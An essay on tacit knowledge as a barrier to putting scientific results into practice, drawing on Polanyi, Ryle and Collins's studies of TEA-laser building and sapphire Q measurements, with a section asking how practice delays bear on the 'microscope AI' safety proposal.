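# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to turning scientific insight into practice

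## Knowing a result and being able to use it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on through contact or practice but have not put, or cannot put, into words, numbers, diagrams or code. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, named the idea in the mid-twentieth century. Sociologists of science have since used it to explain why competent laboratories fail to repeat one another's experiments. Economists and weapons analysts also adopted the idea, because a firm or state that has obtained the drawings for a technology often still needs years and a lot of money to make it work.

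In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi recalled watching a new machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs, imported into Hungary, fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb while its exact counterpart ran successfully in Germany. He told the story in one sentence and did not diagnose the fault, so the cause may have been something other than missing know-how, such as a difference in the glass. But he knew the lamp industry well. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, lists him as a critical contributor to the patent for the krypton lamp, and Gábor (2008), in *Egyesült Izzó*, a history of the Budapest lamp maker Tungsram, includes him in the history of the light bulb. He also thought the case was typical. In passages quoted by Beira, he wrote that "indefinable knowledge is still an essential part of technology" even in modern industries, and that weaving cloth and making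 steel both depend on know-how that nobody can fully specify.

The Hungarian factory had plenty of explicit knowledge, which is knowledge set out in words, numbers, diagrams or code so that others can store and copy it without its author. It lacked know-how, the ability to do something successfully, whether or not the person who has it can explain it. Know-how can be explicit or tacit. Someone who puts up a bookshelf by following the instructions has almost entirely explicit know-how, while a foreman who can hear that a furnace is running badly may be unable to describe what he hears. The definition of tacit knowledge above follows Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, and is deliberately broad. It includes techniques that a technician keeps secret as well as skills that no technician could describe. Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades observing physicists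 at work, sorts these cases into kinds that differ considerably in how hard they are to write down.

### Polanyi's claim

The best-known statement of the idea is Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Polanyi (1962) had already set out the reasoning in *Tacit Knowing*. A cyclist who knows how to stay upright must, in some sense, know how to make the many small movements that keep the bicycle up. Yet the cyclist cannot list those movements, and may ride well with a mistaken theory of them.

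The rule that the cyclist obeys is no mystery to physics. A rider who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v keeps balance by steering into a curve of radius r, where

1/r = g tan θ / v²

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a given lean, then, the sharpness of the turn has to fall with the square of the speed. Polanyi gave this rule in words in *Personal Knowledge*. Hardly any cyclist knows it, and a beginner who memorises it falls off just the same, because nobody can work out the radius in the half-second available.

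Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A batter attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and a blind man attends to whatever the tip of his stick is touching while relying on the jerks of the handle against his palm. Polanyi called the attending "focal" knowing and the relying "subsidiary" knowing. He held that nobody can know the same thing in both ways at once, so a batter who looks at the bat misses the stroke. People can describe what they attend to but can say little or nothing about what they only rely on, which makes up most of a skill.

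Polanyi agreed that motion studies, such as filming a skilled worker, identify some of the movements in a skill and help in training. But he argued that the worker had the skill before anyone made the study, and that a learner who has mastered every fragment still has to find the knack of combining them. He also argued that instructors can't put all of a skill into words, even though they teach skills every day. Their teaching succeeds, in his view, only because an intelligent pupil works at carrying out the instructions, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered "something we have not been able to tell him".

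This applies to intellectual work as well as manual skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi called that knowledge useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. In his day, some 800,000 species of insect were known, and taxonomists needed many years of professional practice before they could classify a new specimen. Recognising a disease or a species therefore takes practice under someone who can already do it, even though it seems to be purely a matter of understanding.

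Scholars disagree about how far the claim extends. Polanyi eventually concluded that all knowledge has a tacit root, since even a written formula means nothing until somebody understands it. The organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas objects to management writers who treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not yet been made explicit; for Polanyi, he argues, it was ineffable by nature. Collins, by contrast, expects researchers to recognise and explain much of what is now tacit as their fields mature. Polanyi also had a political reason to put the claim strongly. According to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared state planning of science, and knowledge too personal for any state to possess was an argument for leaving scientists alone. The weaker version of the claim is enough to explain a delay in practice, which requires only that some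 necessary knowledge is missing from the page when someone needs it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In a 1945 address to the Aristotelian Society in London, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a similar distinction between knowing how (to swim, to argue, to play chess) and knowing that something is the case. He was attacking the view that acting intelligently means first considering a truth about how to act and then applying it. Ryle pointed out that people can also consider a truth well or badly. If considering it well required first considering another truth, that would require considering a third, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act. He also imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The pupil memorises them all and still plays stupidly, because he does not see when each one applies.

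Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their analysis, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she grasps this fact "under a practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do and not just as a description. They observed that "knows how to" works much like "knows where to" and "knows when to" in English, which plainly report knowledge of facts. They also denied that knowing how is the same as being able, arguing that a master pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play. (In the sense of know-how defined earlier, which is an ability, the pianist has lost it.) Critics answer that the practical mode of presentation reintroduces Ryle's distinction under a new name. The dispute hardly matters for the question of delay, because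 even if Stanley and Williamson are correct, the fact that the Hungarian operators lacked was one they could not grasp in the practical way by reading it.

### Understanding time and practice time

The time between a discovery and a group's first reliable use of it therefore has two parts: U, the time the group needs to understand what is true and why, and P, the time it then needs to learn to carry the thing out. If practice begins only when understanding is complete, the whole interval is U + P. A perfect explanation would reduce U to zero but leave P unchanged, so it could speed the group up by a factor of at most (U + P)/P. With such an explanation, a group that would have spent three years understanding a process and one year practising it would need one year instead of four. If understanding took one year and practice three, the group would still need three years instead of four.

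The gap between knowing a result and being able to use it can persist because explanation and practice teach different things. A learner who knows why a process works still has to find out by trial which of its many conditions matter with the equipment and materials at hand. Understanding the process better doesn't shorten the time the apparatus needs for each trial, such as the time a furnace takes to heat up.

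Collins followed a case that comes close to P on its own. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting that sapphire crystals go on vibrating for an exceptionally long time, which makes them attractive as mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the measurements and could not. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. They saw no record-breaking measurement there, but within days the care of the Russian work had convinced them that the result was genuine. They obtained such a measurement themselves only in June 1999, during a return visit by one of the Moscow physicists. By then nobody in Glasgow doubted the claim, and the general method was openly known. The group's leader said that above all they had learned patience from their visitor, who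 would go on varying the set-up by tiny amounts for days, whereas they would once have accepted the figure that kept coming up in a single morning.

Not all of that year was spent on practice, however. The Glasgow group struggled for three weeks with a crystal the Moscow physicist had left behind before he checked his notebooks and found that it was worse than he had told them. The year may also include a little of U, since accepting a result is not quite the same as understanding it.

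The two times also affect each other. A physicist who used to build helium-neon lasers told Collins that lining one up takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Knowing that a thing is possible keeps people trying, and knowing why it works helps them choose what to try next, so when U falls, P should usually fall somewhat too. P also varies enormously between results. It is close to zero for a theorem that a reader only wants to cite, and it can be long for anything that involves growing, casting or aligning. It shrinks when a manufacturer builds the skill into a machine that anyone can buy. Dennis, who writes about nuclear weapons programmes, judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop one, but that it makes early failures more common, raises the cost and adds time. The barrier is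 therefore a delay, and its length has to be measured case by case.

### Microscope AI

The length of that delay matters for microscope AI, a proposal in AI safety that developers should train a model, study its internals, and let people act on what they learn instead of deploying the model. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who led the Clarity team at OpenAI when he put it forward. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counts him among the first to attempt a systematic study of the internals of neural networks. The standard account is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and presented it as his own reading of Olah's views. Olah credits Nick Cammarata with the term and says the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen deeply influenced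 the idea.

According to Hubinger, developers first train a model to predict a large body of data. A model that predicts well has picked up regularities in whatever the data describe. Researchers then use interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network's internal parts represent, to find those regularities and express them in a form people can understand. The model never acts. People use what they learn from it to decide what to do, though Hubinger leaves room for automating that last step. They also don't put questions to the model and trust its answers, as they would with an oracle. Olah illustrates the idea with Google Translate. An ordinary user gets translations from it, while a microscope would give a linguist access to everything the system had implicitly learned about language.

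Microscopes are attractive because they are safer than agents, which act in the world by themselves and can do harm that way. Olah complained that people who worry about this harm had still accepted that somebody must build agents, because agents seem more competitive, a point he mostly agreed with. According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete and was betting mainly on other benefits of interpretability, especially checking models for faults before release. He still thought that if interpretability tools became very good, and the leading group of developers were well ahead of the next, that group might manage with microscopes "for quite some time", perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe.

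That condition makes the proposal a question of time. Two developers might have equally good models. One deploys its model, which begins acting on what it has learned. The other, more cautious, has to extract the knowledge, then wait U for people to understand it and P for them to become able to use it. The cautious developer can stay ahead only if its lead is longer than the extra delay. Hubinger estimates neither the lead nor the delay. He discusses obstacles to extraction and understanding, but not the need for practice: a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, and models beyond human level might work with concepts that people find alien. The rival would also face part of P, since its deployed model would have to get the lamp machine running, either by its own trial and error or with a person's help.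 The part of P that counts against the microscope is therefore the practice that people need and the model can do without.

Reading knowledge out of a network is like a motion study in that both make explicit something that was at work before anyone could state it. Polanyi thought that someone given a list of the movements involved in riding a bicycle would still have to learn to ride. If researchers one day read out of a model why one way of making a material succeeds where others fail, and understand it the same afternoon, could they then make the material, or would they face a year of failures like the one in the Hungarian lamp factory?

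## What makes knowledge tacit, and how it is detected

One more sentence in the manual might have ended the Hungarian lamp factory's trouble if the German users of the machine were keeping a trick to themselves, but no manual would have helped if the factory's operators lacked a feel for hot glass. Collins drew distinctions of this sort in his paper on sapphire, which lists five kinds of knowledge that one scientist can pick up from another in person. His later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from making it explicit.

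### Five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on

Concealed knowledge is whatever experts would rather not tell, along with details that journals have no space to print. A cook conceals knowledge when she gives a friend her recipe but leaves out the anchovies. Experts can conceal things without lying. One laser scientist claimed always to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and Collins describes laboratories that answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. More disclosure would remove the problem, though an observant visitor can often learn without it. In Japanese pottery workshops, according to a study by John Singleton that Collins quotes, masters expect apprentices to steal their secrets and tell an apprentice who asks a question that he should have been watching.

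In mismatched salience, an expert unintentionally leaves out something the learner needs, because the expert does not know what the learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask. Someone telling a guest over the phone how to light an old gas oven may forget to mention holding the knob in for ten seconds, having done it for years without thinking. The guest has never used such a knob and doesn't ask. Better questions would solve this, and people ask better questions once they have watched each other work. The expert can't solve it alone by explaining everything, because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, so any explanation depends on a guess about what the other person already knows.

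Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone touch, but not by words, diagrams or photographs. It is easier to hand someone a ripe avocado than to describe how soft it should be. The Glasgow physicists had the same difficulty with the grease on the thread that held their crystal, because no vocabulary exists for exact amounts of lard.

Experts sometimes do something that matters without realising it. A baker who always leaves dough in the same corner of the kitchen may not know that the warmth there makes it rise. A friend who learns in that kitchen will probably put the bowl in the same corner, and neither of them will notice that the baker has passed on any knowledge. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge. Better science removes it, because anyone can write down the cause once somebody has found it.

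Early laser builders copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered. Whether this counts as knowledge is disputed. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that nobody in such a case seems to have known anything about the lead. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, treats being able to do a thing as enough for knowing. Thornton's objection is fair as a point about the word "knowledge", but it makes no difference to the length of a delay, because a builder who works from a published description and chooses a longer lead will still have a laser that doesn't work.

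The last of the five kinds is called uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, because people disagree about whether it can ever be explained. Native speakers of English say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", yet few of them could give the rule. They learned it by unconsciously imitating the people around them. Reductionists expect brain science to explain such abilities one day, which would make them unrecognised knowledge, like the baker's warm corner. Others hold that language is a social accomplishment that no study of brains will ever explain. Collins left the dispute open, since new experiments will always pass through a stage at which nobody fully understands them. For now, people acquire this kind of knowledge by belonging to the community that has it.

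### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Collins's 2010 book groups four of the five kinds (concealed, mismatched, ostensive and unrecognised knowledge) as relational tacit knowledge. People could make each of them explicit, and whether they do depends on their relationships with one another and on what anyone has discovered so far. Collins admits that the category is a ragbag, and he adds one more kind to it. An old warehouseman who could never list the contents of his store from memory will walk straight to the right shelf when someone shows him a broken part. His employer could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but as long as he is reliable it may be cheaper not to. Collins argues that people can make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once, because there will always be secrets, misjudged explanations and things that scientists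 have not yet discovered.

The book divides the fifth kind between the two remaining headings, according to whether the obstacle is the human body or the need to live among other people.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body. Collins invites touch typists to write out the three rows of letters on the keyboard from memory. He had no idea where the letters were, although his fingers found them accurately as he typed the passage. He argues that Polanyi's rule for balancing on a bicycle is also complete enough to follow, but people are too slow to use it. On a small asteroid with almost no gravity, the bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could look up the correct steering angle in a booklet. Collins concludes that there is nothing deep about somatic knowledge and that engineers can in principle build it into machines, even if some skills depend on properties of tendon or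 brain tissue that are very hard to reproduce in other materials.

However, a machine that balances a bicycle does not teach anyone to ride. Thornton objects that Collins confuses a task with a person's knowledge of how to do it, which implies that a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit when an engineer elsewhere builds a robot. The objection is correct for people who have to do the task themselves, because they still need practice. The robot helps them only if it can take over the task.

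In Collins's view, collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding through traffic also requires a sense of when to catch a driver's eye and how much room others will give, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi. Knowing how close to walk to a stranger on the pavement is also collective. A written rule about this would need further rules for judging what counts as "too close" at night, in a crowd or in another country, and the customs would keep changing.

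A person can take part in a field mostly by talking. Collins has made no significant contribution to gravitational-wave experiments, yet he succeeded in an "imitation game", a test of whether he could pass for a physicist in that field. A person can therefore absorb much of a field's collective knowledge without being able to do its laboratory work.

In 2010, Collins also thought nobody could foresee how to build a machine with this social sense. One of his examples was that people easily read badly garbled text, but language models can now do this too. His point about changing customs has held up better, because a model's training data also go out of date.

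The two schemes fit together as follows.

| Kind in the sapphire paper | What the learner needs | Kind in the 2010 book |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | More disclosure | Relational |
| Mismatched salience | Better questions | Relational |
| Ostensive | Demonstration | Relational |
| Unrecognised | Better science, or luck in copying | Relational |
| Uncognised or uncognisable, where the body is the obstacle | Practice | Somatic |
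| Uncognised or uncognisable, where the skill is social | Membership of a community | Collective |

Practice and membership do not make anything explicit. They put more people in possession of knowledge that stays tacit.

Ostensive and somatic knowledge are the hardest kinds to tell apart. One of the Glasgow physicists could tell by looking at the band of grease on a crystal whether there was enough. Showing a newcomer a good band takes a moment, but the newcomer may need many attempts before judging the next one correctly. As a rough test, if the learner can't do the thing straight after seeing it done, the knowledge still missing is somatic.

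Learners can't easily tell the kinds apart either. Collins observes that all three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them, which he thinks is why nobody had separated them before. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry applied the scheme to a study in which he and his colleagues filmed visits to the doctor, then interviewed the doctors and patients while showing them the recording. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had merely failed to notice at the time. This is some evidence that relational knowledge is common, but the method favours it because interviews can only collect what people can say.

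### Turner's objection to collective knowledge

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, denies that groups have tacit knowledge beyond the habits of their members. He was already arguing this in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), which Collins cites. Suppose two cyclists get through Amsterdam equally well. This doesn't prove that they share a knowledge of the city's customs, because each learned from a different series of near misses and scoldings, and they may have ended up with different habits that happen to produce similar riding.

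In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". He thinks Collins's evidence shows that people learn from dealing with one another, which is a social fact, but not that the group possesses something as a group. Turner traces the mistake to the neo-Kantian philosophers, who treated what people must logically presuppose as if it were a fact about what a group has in common. He thinks a purely social account explains everything Collins needs to explain. In an earlier paper, *Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012), he also rejected the idea that experts explain a skill by retrieving sentences stored inside them. He argued that they compose something new for a particular audience, relying on their ability to understand those listeners.

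Collins answers individualists by pointing to what happens when someone leaves the group. A fluent speaker locked in a room for a day comes out fluent, but after many years away would sound out of date because the language would have changed. He concludes that the individual is only "a temporary and leaky repository of collective knowledge". For anyone who finds talk of group minds mysterious, he suggests picturing all the brains that speech connects as one big neural network, since the gaps between brains are no more of an obstacle than the gaps between neurons in a single head.

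The argument from isolation shows that people need continuing contact with others to keep a skill current. Turner can accept that, since individual habits also drift when nobody corrects them. The argument does not show that contact gives everybody the same thing, so it does not refute his simpler account. The disagreement has little effect on how long a delay lasts, because both men would expect a newcomer to need time among practitioners. It matters more to anyone who hopes to collect a laboratory's knowledge. If Turner is right, two of its members may succeed by different habits, and an interviewer who questions both would get two separate accounts that do not combine into one.

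### Two ways of inferring tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is not written down, so researchers have to infer it. According to Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who has written about the American nuclear weapons laboratories, they can infer it when experts rely on judgement they cannot turn into rules, or when people fail to copy a technique from documents alone.

The typist who cannot draw the keyboard is an example of the first. This kind of evidence is easy to get and to overrate. Experts may have reasons to claim that their work cannot be written down. Lynch's *At the margins of tacit knowledge* describes the line between tacit and explicit as a strategic resource in labour conflicts and in the defence of professional autonomy. Even sincere experts are only reporting on how they themselves work, and someone else may get the same result by another method. Chess grandmasters cannot fully explain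 how they recognise a promising position, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus inferred that no computer would ever beat one. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997 by calculating a few more moves ahead than people can, although Dreyfus was right that no one had turned the grandmasters' judgement into rules.

A failed attempt to copy a technique is better evidence of a delay, because the failure is itself the delay. But copying fails for many reasons. Collins himself mentions poor hand-eye coordination and a lack of the right equipment or specimens. The laboratory that already has the technique working may be keeping secrets, or its paper may omit a fact that could be stated in a sentence. The copyists may have too little money or give up too soon, or the original result may be wrong.

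Secrecy and omitted facts are hard to treat as alternatives to tacit knowledge, because Collins's definition includes them. A researcher who shows that documents were not enough has therefore found tacit knowledge only in this broad sense, and all of it may be expressible in words. This affects one of the best-known cases, since Collins now says that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. To test for a stronger kind, the copyists can send the source laboratory as many written questions as they like. If the answers fix the problem, it came from a secret or an omission, as with the poor crystal that held up the Glasgow group.

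To check whether equipment or specimens caused a learner's failure, the expert can try the work at the learner's bench with the learner's materials. If the expert succeeds, they were not the cause. The evidence is stronger if the learner then succeeds somewhere else. Western physicists had suspected that the Russians had special crystals, but that explanation became less plausible when a member of the Glasgow team obtained the high figure at Stanford, on an American-grown sample with no Russian present.

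Effort is harder to isolate, because a visit changes it. The trust the Glasgow group gained in Moscow made it try harder, so persistence contributed to its later success, along with anything it learned by watching. Researchers could separate the two if they knew how many attempts each group had made. Collins proposes that scientists publish such figures, which he calls a "second order measure of skill". In his made-up example, a paper would report that the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. A group that stopped trying to repeat the work after 20 runs would then know it had hardly started, while one that had failed 300 times would have good reason to think it was missing something.

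The strongest evidence would come from comparing several groups with similar equipment, budgets and numbers of attempts. Some would have only documents, while others would also have written answers, a demonstration or a long stay. If written answers were enough, the obstacle was concealment or mismatched salience. If a single demonstration was enough, it was probably ostensive knowledge or an unrecognised habit. If people succeeded only after much practice of their own, the knowledge was somatic. Historical cases seldom allow such a clean comparison, and a group without contact may eventually succeed on its own. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication of the Russian result.

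All of this assumes that the original result is genuine and that everyone can recognise success. Scientists could recognise it with sapphire. A high figure was hard to explain away, because a badly mounted crystal loses energy and stops ringing too early, while almost nothing makes it ring too long by accident. In a real controversy, scientists lack this check. They can tell whether an experiment was done competently only by whether it gave the right answer, which is what they are arguing about. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, add that scientists get out of it by judging one another's skill and trustworthiness, which itself takes collective tacit knowledge.

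Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension here and questions some of the conclusions Collins draws from his examples. Saying that a laboratory failed because it lacked tacit knowledge assumes there was a real effect to find, but the regress suggests that nobody can establish this independently during a dispute. Inferring tacit knowledge from failed copying is therefore safest with devices such as lasers, which plainly either work or don't.

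## Copying an experiment from its written description

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how one laboratory learns a technique from another. He chose a new gas laser as his case, partly because success with a laser is easy to recognise, and found that reading contributed very little to the learning.

### The TEA laser

A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through the gas. Above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, the discharge usually collapses into an arc, a narrow spark that can't drive the laser. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to raise the pressure to get more power. Early in 1970, when no other laboratory had got past about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence research laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Its builders used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the discharge across the beam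 instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric".

The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would already own. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A more advanced version, the double-discharge laser, might take several weeks because of the machining. Both times are for experienced builders, so any extra time a newcomer needed was spent learning.

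In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the TEA laser, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. About thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing every three months, but the early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, and some physicists thought they would have misled a builder more than they helped. One group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

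The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that had already built a working laser. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period, for instance as a student or visiting fellow. Builders often failed after a visit and had to go back or telephone. Twice, physicists told Collins about trying to learn from somebody who had all the details of the design but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed. Two anecdotes are not much evidence for tacit knowledge, but they are better evidence than the failures of people who only read articles, because these learners could ask questions.

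The source laboratories could not have told visitors everything even if they had wanted to, because they didn't fully understand the device. One physicist had four contradictory theories of how the double-discharge laser worked. Another, at the Canadian laboratory, realised that a different group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience.

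The best-known episode concerns the electrodes of one double-discharge laser design. The source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that a conversation between the two British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the whole apparatus might cost. This is a case of mismatched salience, because the first laboratory had plenty of explicit knowledge about the electrodes but didn't know how little of it mattered.

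### Rivals who did not ask each other

That conversation never took place because the British laboratories hardly spoke to one another. Nearly all their help came from North America or from a British government defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six British laboratories, neither laboratory had heard of the other's work on the laser. But ignorance wasn't the main reason, since they arranged no new contacts after learning the names from Collins's interviews. When he later told one laboratory about useful progress at another, it didn't follow up.

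The laboratories were competing. One university group had been refused a grant because its project resembled one elsewhere, and several small laboratories feared that bigger ones would take their ideas and develop them faster. Nobody reported that a laboratory had refused a visitor outright, but some hosts showed only part of the equipment or held back whatever the visitor didn't think to ask about. Grimbledon was far enough ahead of the universities to share freely, until the number of enquiries became a burden. Teaching also took up the inventors' time. One of them told Collins that demands for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a full year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles.

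Personal ties strongly influenced who learned from whom. Six of the twelve links came from earlier exchanges of information on other subjects, and another five involved direct or indirect acquaintances. In one case, a physicist at the learning laboratory had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. Rivalry therefore caused some of the delay at these laboratories. A group with a willing teacher would have lost less time, but still some, because even the most willing teacher would not have known to warn anyone about a transformer he thought unimportant.

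Collins never claimed that building the laser from a written description was impossible. He noted that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a double-discharge laser, although the simpler design seems not to have occurred to them, so able groups could evidently work out a good deal for themselves. He found laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, which favoured the well connected. To look for isolated builders, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These methods turned up nobody new, but they located only three, four and one, respectively, of the laboratories he already knew about, so they could easily have missed an isolated reader who had built the laser.

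Later articles were also much better. One gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a tool to cut the electrodes. An American university group set out to follow it and first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another workshop machine them. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work. Still, the article confirms that the early ones left out a great deal that their authors could have written down, and the telephone call suggests that readers still had trouble knowing which details to take seriously.

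### How to measure the ringing of a crystal

The sapphire measurements took much longer to copy, and Collins was able to watch some of the learning as it happened. What the Moscow physicists had measured was the quality factor, Q, which says how long an object rings after something sets it vibrating. If f is the frequency of the vibration, the ringing shrinks to half its original size in a time

t = Q ln 2 / (π f)

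The crystals that Collins saw vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The Moscow group reported Q values up to 4 × 10⁸. At that frequency, the ringing would take about 37 minutes to halve. Until 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, at which the ringing would halve in less than five minutes.

To measure Q, experimenters loop a single thread around the middle of a sapphire cylinder, usually 5 to 10 centimetres long, and clamp the two ends of the thread above it, so that the crystal hangs like a pendulum. They put it in a chamber and pump out the air. An oscillating electric field, tuned to the crystal's own frequency, sets it ringing. They then switch off the field and use a laser to track the movement of one end of the crystal as the ringing dies away. The rate of decay gives Q. The measurement takes about 20 minutes for a good crystal and only a minute or so for a poor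 one.

The difficulty is that the ringing also dies away for reasons that have nothing to do with sapphire. Energy escapes through the thread, through friction at the clamp and into any air left in the chamber. The losses add up:

1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (everything else)

If the Western crystals were as good as Moscow's best, a reading of 5 × 10⁷ meant that seven-eighths of the lost energy was escaping outside the crystal. The experimenters could not tell from any reading where it went, so they could only change something, pump the chamber down again and see whether the figure rose.

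### What the Glasgow group learned

The Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in the Glasgow laboratory for a week in 1998 and again in 1999. During the second visit, the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory between one Sunday and the next. In mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸ in a piece of Russian sapphire, the first such value in the West, and then a similar one in a crystal grown in America. Collins doesn't say how far above 10⁸ they got, so their results may still have been well below Moscow's best.

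Several habits contributed. The classifications below are Collins's, except for patience, which he discusses separately.

| Matter | What the Glasgow group learned | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | To pump for about half as long, and save the best vacuum for the final run | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Length of thread | To hang the crystal as close to the clamp as possible | Concealed or mismatched salience |
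| Clamp | How much care to take, and to keep making minute adjustments | Ostensive |
| Thread | To use fine silk for most runs and polished tungsten for the last | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Grease | What to put on the thread, and how much | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Patience | To go on for days after the figure seems to have settled | Mismatched salience |

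Halving the pumping time, which had been two and a half hours before each measurement, gave the Glasgow physicists time for more attempts, though they learned nothing about sapphire from it. Using a short thread had a similar effect. A thread drains energy from the crystal if one of its natural frequencies lies close to the crystal's. A short thread's frequencies are further apart, so a match is less likely. Glasgow had been using threads about as long as those the finished gravitational-wave detectors would need, which made sense for people thinking about detectors but wasted set-ups. Both tips reduced P, the time a group needs for practice, by letting the group practise faster.

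The choice of thread depended on the clamp. The Glasgow group had begun with steel piano wire. Tungsten could perform about twice as well as silk, but it needed polishing to just the right degree and was much more sensitive to how the clamp gripped it. The group's leader thought silk was less sensitive because it is soft enough to compress. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply at the point of entry without cutting it. This requirement is easy to understand in writing, but the Glasgow physicists learned how much attention it needed by watching how many times the visitor went back to adjust the clamp.

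Grease has become the most famous part of the story. Checkhov sometimes coated a thicker thread with pork fat, hung the crystal in it, and then replaced it with a fine thread that sat in the track of fat left behind. At other times he ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin, and began noting in their laboratory books whose grease they had used. Human grease was not the whole explanation, since the two methods were interchangeable and the group's leader considered patience most important. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial about tacit knowledge and reproducibility, nevertheless presents it as the complete solution.

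Some of what the Western groups were missing had been in print since 1985. In an English edition of their book on the subject, Braginsky and two colleagues mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also has a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. Readers could easily assume the thread was drawn short for convenience, and they had no way of knowing that the fat deserved days of attention.

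Collins rightly attributes only some of the twenty years of delay to tacit knowledge. Success was also possible without a visit from Moscow. The Australian group that reported a replication in July 1999 had hung its crystal on tungsten wire, and an American group obtained high values in glass by an entirely different method. Collins mentions both only briefly. He doesn't say how many attempts the Australians needed or whom they had talked to, so their success doesn't show that the published descriptions were enough.

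### Trust and the measure of difficulty

Western physicists who kept failing to copy the Moscow experiment had to decide whether to continue, and before 1998 their evidence about the Moscow group was mixed. The group's claim contradicted no accepted theory, and Kip Thorne, a well-known Caltech theorist, had vouched for Braginsky in the West for two decades. But an earlier Moscow experiment on another subject had led to a public disagreement with Robert Dicke, a famous American experimentalist, which some American physicists still considered unresolved. The group had also done nothing to dispel the suspicion that it had developed special crystals for military use.

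The Glasgow group still trusted Checkhov after wasting three weeks on his poor crystal. They had tried 20 different suspensions and never got beyond 2 × 10⁷ before he told them what was wrong. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence almost as disproof. The leader of the group kept his trust because he had already seen Checkhov's judgement prove right on smaller matters. When Checkhov suggested a slight change, the readings would improve, and when he warned that a change would make things worse, it did.

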